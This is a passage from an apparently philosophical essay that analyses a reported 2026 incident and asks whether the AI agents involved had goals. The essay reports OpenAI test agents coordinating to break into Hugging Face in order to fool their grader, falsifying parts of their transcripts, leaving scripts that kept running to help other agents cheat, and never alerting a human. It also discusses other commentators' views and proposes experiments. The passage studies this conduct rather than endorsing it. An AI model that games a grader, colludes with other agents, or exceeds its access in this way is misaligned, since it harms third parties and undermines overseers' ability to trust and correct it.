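times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents with easier tasks may simply have finished before they found the messages. Even so, the same models behaved very differently depending on the task, so we can't explain who joined in by citing the model alone.

### The answers or the grader

The first explanation was that the agents had intended to steal the answers to their test, as Fortune (2026) reported on July 22. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that its AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

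Wijk and colleagues found a different motive. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records that would show how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

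Both explanations cite beliefs and goals, but they make different predictions. An agent that wanted only the answers would have stopped searching once it could produce them, but these agents kept searching for days. Evidence can therefore correct a claim about what the agents wanted, which would be odd if such claims added nothing to the explanation.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in posts about the incident, argued that a description in terms of beliefs and goals compresses what the agents did. Saying that they wanted to pass and thought the grader would read their transcripts explains why they kept working after they had the flags, tried to alter their own records and attacked a company that wasn't running the test. This short description covers a great deal of data, which is Dennett's standard for a real pattern. It can also be tested, because it implies that the agents would have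 stopped if they had learned the truth about the grader. Millière leaves open whether anything inside the models matches the description.

Some rivals to his description do not have this consequence. If the agents were only copying one another, or if training had made them attack any system they could reach, the truth about the grader should have made little difference.

The transcripts contain two rough approximations to the test. One agent planned a risky experiment to learn more about the grader, but called it off after deciding that the evidence for its flag was already strong enough and that the experiment might make it fail its own task. An agent that wanted to pass would behave this way. Activity against Hugging Face also dropped sharply on July 12, after the agents had found little that would help them fool the grader. But many runs had ended by then, including those of the attack's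 main coordinators, so the rival explanations also predict a drop.

Nobody has run the direct test. OpenAI didn't let the investigators query the research model, and told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either.

A wish to pass doesn't explain everything either. Some agents near the end of their budgets set up scripts to send the others information about the grader after they had shut down. These scripts could make an agent fail its own task, and the agent would gain nothing from what they revealed. Other agents crashed their own runs in similar experiments. To explain this, we have to add a wish to help other agents or a habit of doing what they ask. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Each addition makes the description longer, but it is still far shorter than 70,000 messages.

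### The decisions behind the "trying"

In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts the intentional stance as one tool among others, and often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do. But he thinks we also need the design stance, to find out where the "trying" came from. He objects to people who treat a model's goals as the only explanation worth pursuing, because they leave out the decisions of the people who built it. In this case, he says, OpenAI removed the safeguards, set tasks with no solution and no way to quit, left an indirect route to the internet and didn't monitor what happened.

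Salvaggio also rejects a strict design stance, which treats language models as completely predictable. Designers don't control every output, but they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the model can act. His disagreement with Millière is therefore smaller than it looks, because Millière describes the pattern in what the agents did, while Salvaggio asks who created the conditions for it.

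They differ more over how to interpret the agents' cooperation. Salvaggio says that 1,200 agents are really one model run 1,200 times, which is nearly right, since two models were involved. This helps explain why so many agents had the same ideas, but not why they did different things. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, others recruited volunteers, and the volunteers ruined their own runs. Copies of a model share the same weights, so these differences must have come from their tasks and budgets, from what they had read, or from chance in how the software picked each word. Unlike the agents that read Vaid's planted records, these agents could also answer one another, so their messages were more than a fixed input. The case therefore strongly supports the explanatory claim that a good explanation must cite the agents' interactions.

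Salvaggio also offers an explanation for the model's persistence. Training rewards text that leads to answers a computer can check, and so favours words such as "perhaps", which keep the text going. A model trained this way carries on even when there is no answer to find. That may be why the agents didn't give up, but the same explanation would fit just as well if each agent had spent five days attacking its own program and never thought about the grader.

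Other critics think that belief and desire are the wrong terms. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026), an essay in Noema, calls language models "plot extenders". It argues that they continue a story already under way, but can't notice that it has become absurd and ask whether to go on. The essay says that people can do this, and that a plan becomes their own when they do.

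One agent's reasoning fits this description well: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent judged that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a real person and ask for access to data, because it considered this social engineering. The other agent then dropped the idea. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were only extending a different plot. But if joining in and refusing both count as extending a plot, their account doesn't help us predict which an agent will do.

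In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi unaided, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. Navaroli also cites the Associated Press's warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Her comparison is a good argument against "rogue" but a poor one against "want", because we naturally explain what the child did by saying that the child wanted to play a game and remembered how the password worked. Navaroli herself mentions the child's motivation. The title of a September 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the breach to human decisions rather than to rogue AI, which is also compatible with saying that the agents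 had goals.

The strongest answer to these critics is that describing the agents in human terms predicts more of their behavior. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) accepts that we could also describe them as algorithms conditioned by their training data. But he argues that this view would need a new theory for each kind of cooperation, whereas someone who expected the agents to behave roughly like people would have been much less surprised by the hierarchy, the arguments and the self-sacrifice. He uses human terms without claiming that the agents feel anything, just as we say that Amazon wants something without supposing that the company has feelings.

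Much of this is hindsight, although Goedecke cites a 2009 essay as an early prediction of coordinated, self-sacrificing agents. A general likeness to people would also lead us to expect things that didn't happen. If 700 people spent days on something that many of them had admitted was wrong, at least one would probably tell somebody. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Millière's description fits this behavior better, because alerting a human wouldn't have helped an agent to pass.

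We also shouldn't treat how natural the description feels as evidence for it. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, proposes that people see agency in fluent conversation because, throughout our evolution, only living and vulnerable creatures could produce it. She expects people to respond this way even when they believe a system has no mind. If she is right, we would find it natural to say "the agents wanted to pass" whether or not it was true, so we should judge the description by how well it predicts what the agents do.

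### Who is responsible

A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk building OpenAI's defence for it. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) had argued in July that hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

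These are good reasons to be careful with the word "rogue", but they don't show that the agents lacked goals. Nor does explaining the intrusion by the agents' goals necessarily make the company less to blame. Suppose a farmer leaves the gate open, knowing that his dog wants to chase sheep. The dog's desire explains why it attacked the neighbour's flock, and the farmer is more to blame because he knew about it. OpenAI's blame likewise depends largely on what its staff knew and when. Its report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July, before the intrusion. Investigators can ask who noticed and what they did about it.

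Fernández-Macías (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* that the agents had no goals of their own and broke out to serve an assigned goal better, which he calls obedience and not rebellion. From this he also concludes that accountability rests with whoever sets the goals and the conditions. But that conclusion doesn't depend on the agents having no goals of their own. Employers often have to answer for what their employees do at work, even though employees have their own goals. Even if the agents did too, OpenAI chose their tasks and decided which safeguards to turn off. "You have to be able to contain it," the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American.

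The choice of explanation matters more for preventing the next incident. Closing the route to the internet would be enough if that route had been the only cause. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI plans to strengthen its security, monitor its agents' reasoning and change how it trains its models. Only the change in training is meant to affect what an agent would do if it found another way out.

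### Whose goals were they?

Even if the agents had goals, those goals may not have been their own. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that these are imposed from outside. He argues that living things have purposes of their own because in nature purposes arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour. He thinks current AI systems lack this synergy, even when they pursue goals their makers didn't want. But he doesn't restrict such purposes to organisms in principle, and sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could acquire them.

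It is hard to say exactly what purpose OpenAI imposed on these agents. They were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail, but they pursued a passing score by other means. Shea can say that training imposed this purpose too, although nobody intended it. But nobody intended the drives that natural selection gave animals either, so he has to explain why training imposes a purpose from outside while evolution gives an animal one of its own. His case depends on his appeal to how purposes arise in nature, which is meant to explain this difference.

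Another objection is that the origin of a goal doesn't matter. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses "want" for "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". In this sense the agents wanted to pass, whoever gave them that aim. Gowers's definition is enough for predicting or containing an agent. It doesn't refute Shea, who is also concerned with how we should treat AI systems, where the source of a purpose might matter.

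The philosopher Tom Cochrane proposes a stricter test in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He regards a mental state as a task performed to achieve a goal, so whether AI agents have minds depends on whether they have their own goals. He counts an agent's goals as its own only if they don't depend on a human's goals. A thermostat regulates the temperature, but the goal is its owner's. AI agents develop sub-goals that nobody expected, but Cochrane thinks these are meaningless without the aims that people set. In the same way, a footballer's run past a defender is pointless unless the player is trying to score. Living things pass the test, in his view, because their minds developed out of the processes that keep them alive.

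The agents that ruined their own runs to help others are a problem for this test. No human had given them the goal of helping other agents cheat, and it conflicted with the goal OpenAI had given them. Cochrane could say that the goal still came from people, because people trained the agents to collaborate. But many of our own goals come from parents and teachers in that sense, and we don't conclude that those goals belong to someone else.

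Shea and Cochrane both hold that whether a goal is an agent's own depends on where the goal came from, so two agents with identical workings could differ in whether their goals were their own. This is close to the constitutive claim, that which goal lay behind an action depends partly on the agent's interactions. But the history that matters to Shea and Cochrane is mainly how the agent came to exist, not what it exchanged with others on a message board.

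Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024) go further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*, arguing that living agents aren't algorithms at all. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but an organism lives in a world where nothing comes labelled as relevant, so it has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem before it can solve anything. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can completely capture this ability, and that it comes from the way living things constantly rebuild and maintain themselves.

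Yet the OpenAI agents seem to have done something similar. They noticed traces of other agents, which nobody had told them about, and saw that those agents could be useful. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that OpenAI had already defined the agents' problem, and that the agents learned what tends to be relevant from text written by living people. That is fair, but it means that an algorithm can learn much of this ability from such text. Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion is also about organisms, and even if no algorithm could do everything an organism does, it wouldn't follow that only organisms can have goals.

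### What evidence would decide?

The agents' written reasoning has already overturned the theory that they were mainly after the answers. It is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong account of its arithmetic, because the agents wrote it while they were deciding what to do. It could still be misleading. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the ones the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. The transcripts were also so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, a model that had taken part in the attack and that they caught making mistakes in its analysis.

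None of this shows what was going on inside the model. If OpenAI kept the research model's weights, its researchers could train a probe to detect whether the model expected the grader to read its transcript. They could then edit the internal state that the probe detected, as Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's representation of the discs. If the agents then stopped targeting Hugging Face, a representationalist would have good reason to say that they had been acting on a belief about the grader. If nobody could find such a state, an interpretationist could still defend Millière's description as an account of a pattern in the agents' behaviour.

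Reruns would test the pattern itself. Researchers could put fresh copies of the model in a sealed imitation of the original environment and change one fact at a time. The main explanations predict different results:

| Change | They wanted to pass | They copied other agents | They attack whatever they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that the grader checks only the flag | Attack stops | Attack continues | Attack continues |
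| Agents see no messages about the attack | Some still look for ways to study the grader | Attack stops | Attack continues, with less coordination |
| Agents with solvable tasks see the messages | Few join | Most join | Most join |

In the original incident, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. If that share fell to 40% once agents knew the truth about the grader, a wish to pass would explain only part of the behaviour. Researchers would also have to check that the agents believed what they were told, since an agent that suspected a trick might still carry on for the same reason. They could run these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol today, but the results might not apply to the research model, which did most of the work in the attack.

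Information about the agents' training is also missing. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI. Fernández-Macías writes that agents had already begun to coordinate and hack during training, and that training had reinforced this behaviour by the time OpenAI wiped their communication channels before the July tests. If so, what earlier agents did together had shaped the model's weights, and later copies would tend to repeat it even without reading the earlier messages.

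Researchers could check this by putting copies of the model saved before and after that training in the same situation. If only the later copies joined the attack, what OpenAI had rewarded would largely explain the attack, as Salvaggio would expect. If the earlier copies joined as readily, the impossible tasks and the other agents would explain more of it. But training might have given the later copies a stronger wish to pass, or only a habit of joining in. To find out which, researchers would have to tell those copies the truth about the grader and see whether they stopped.
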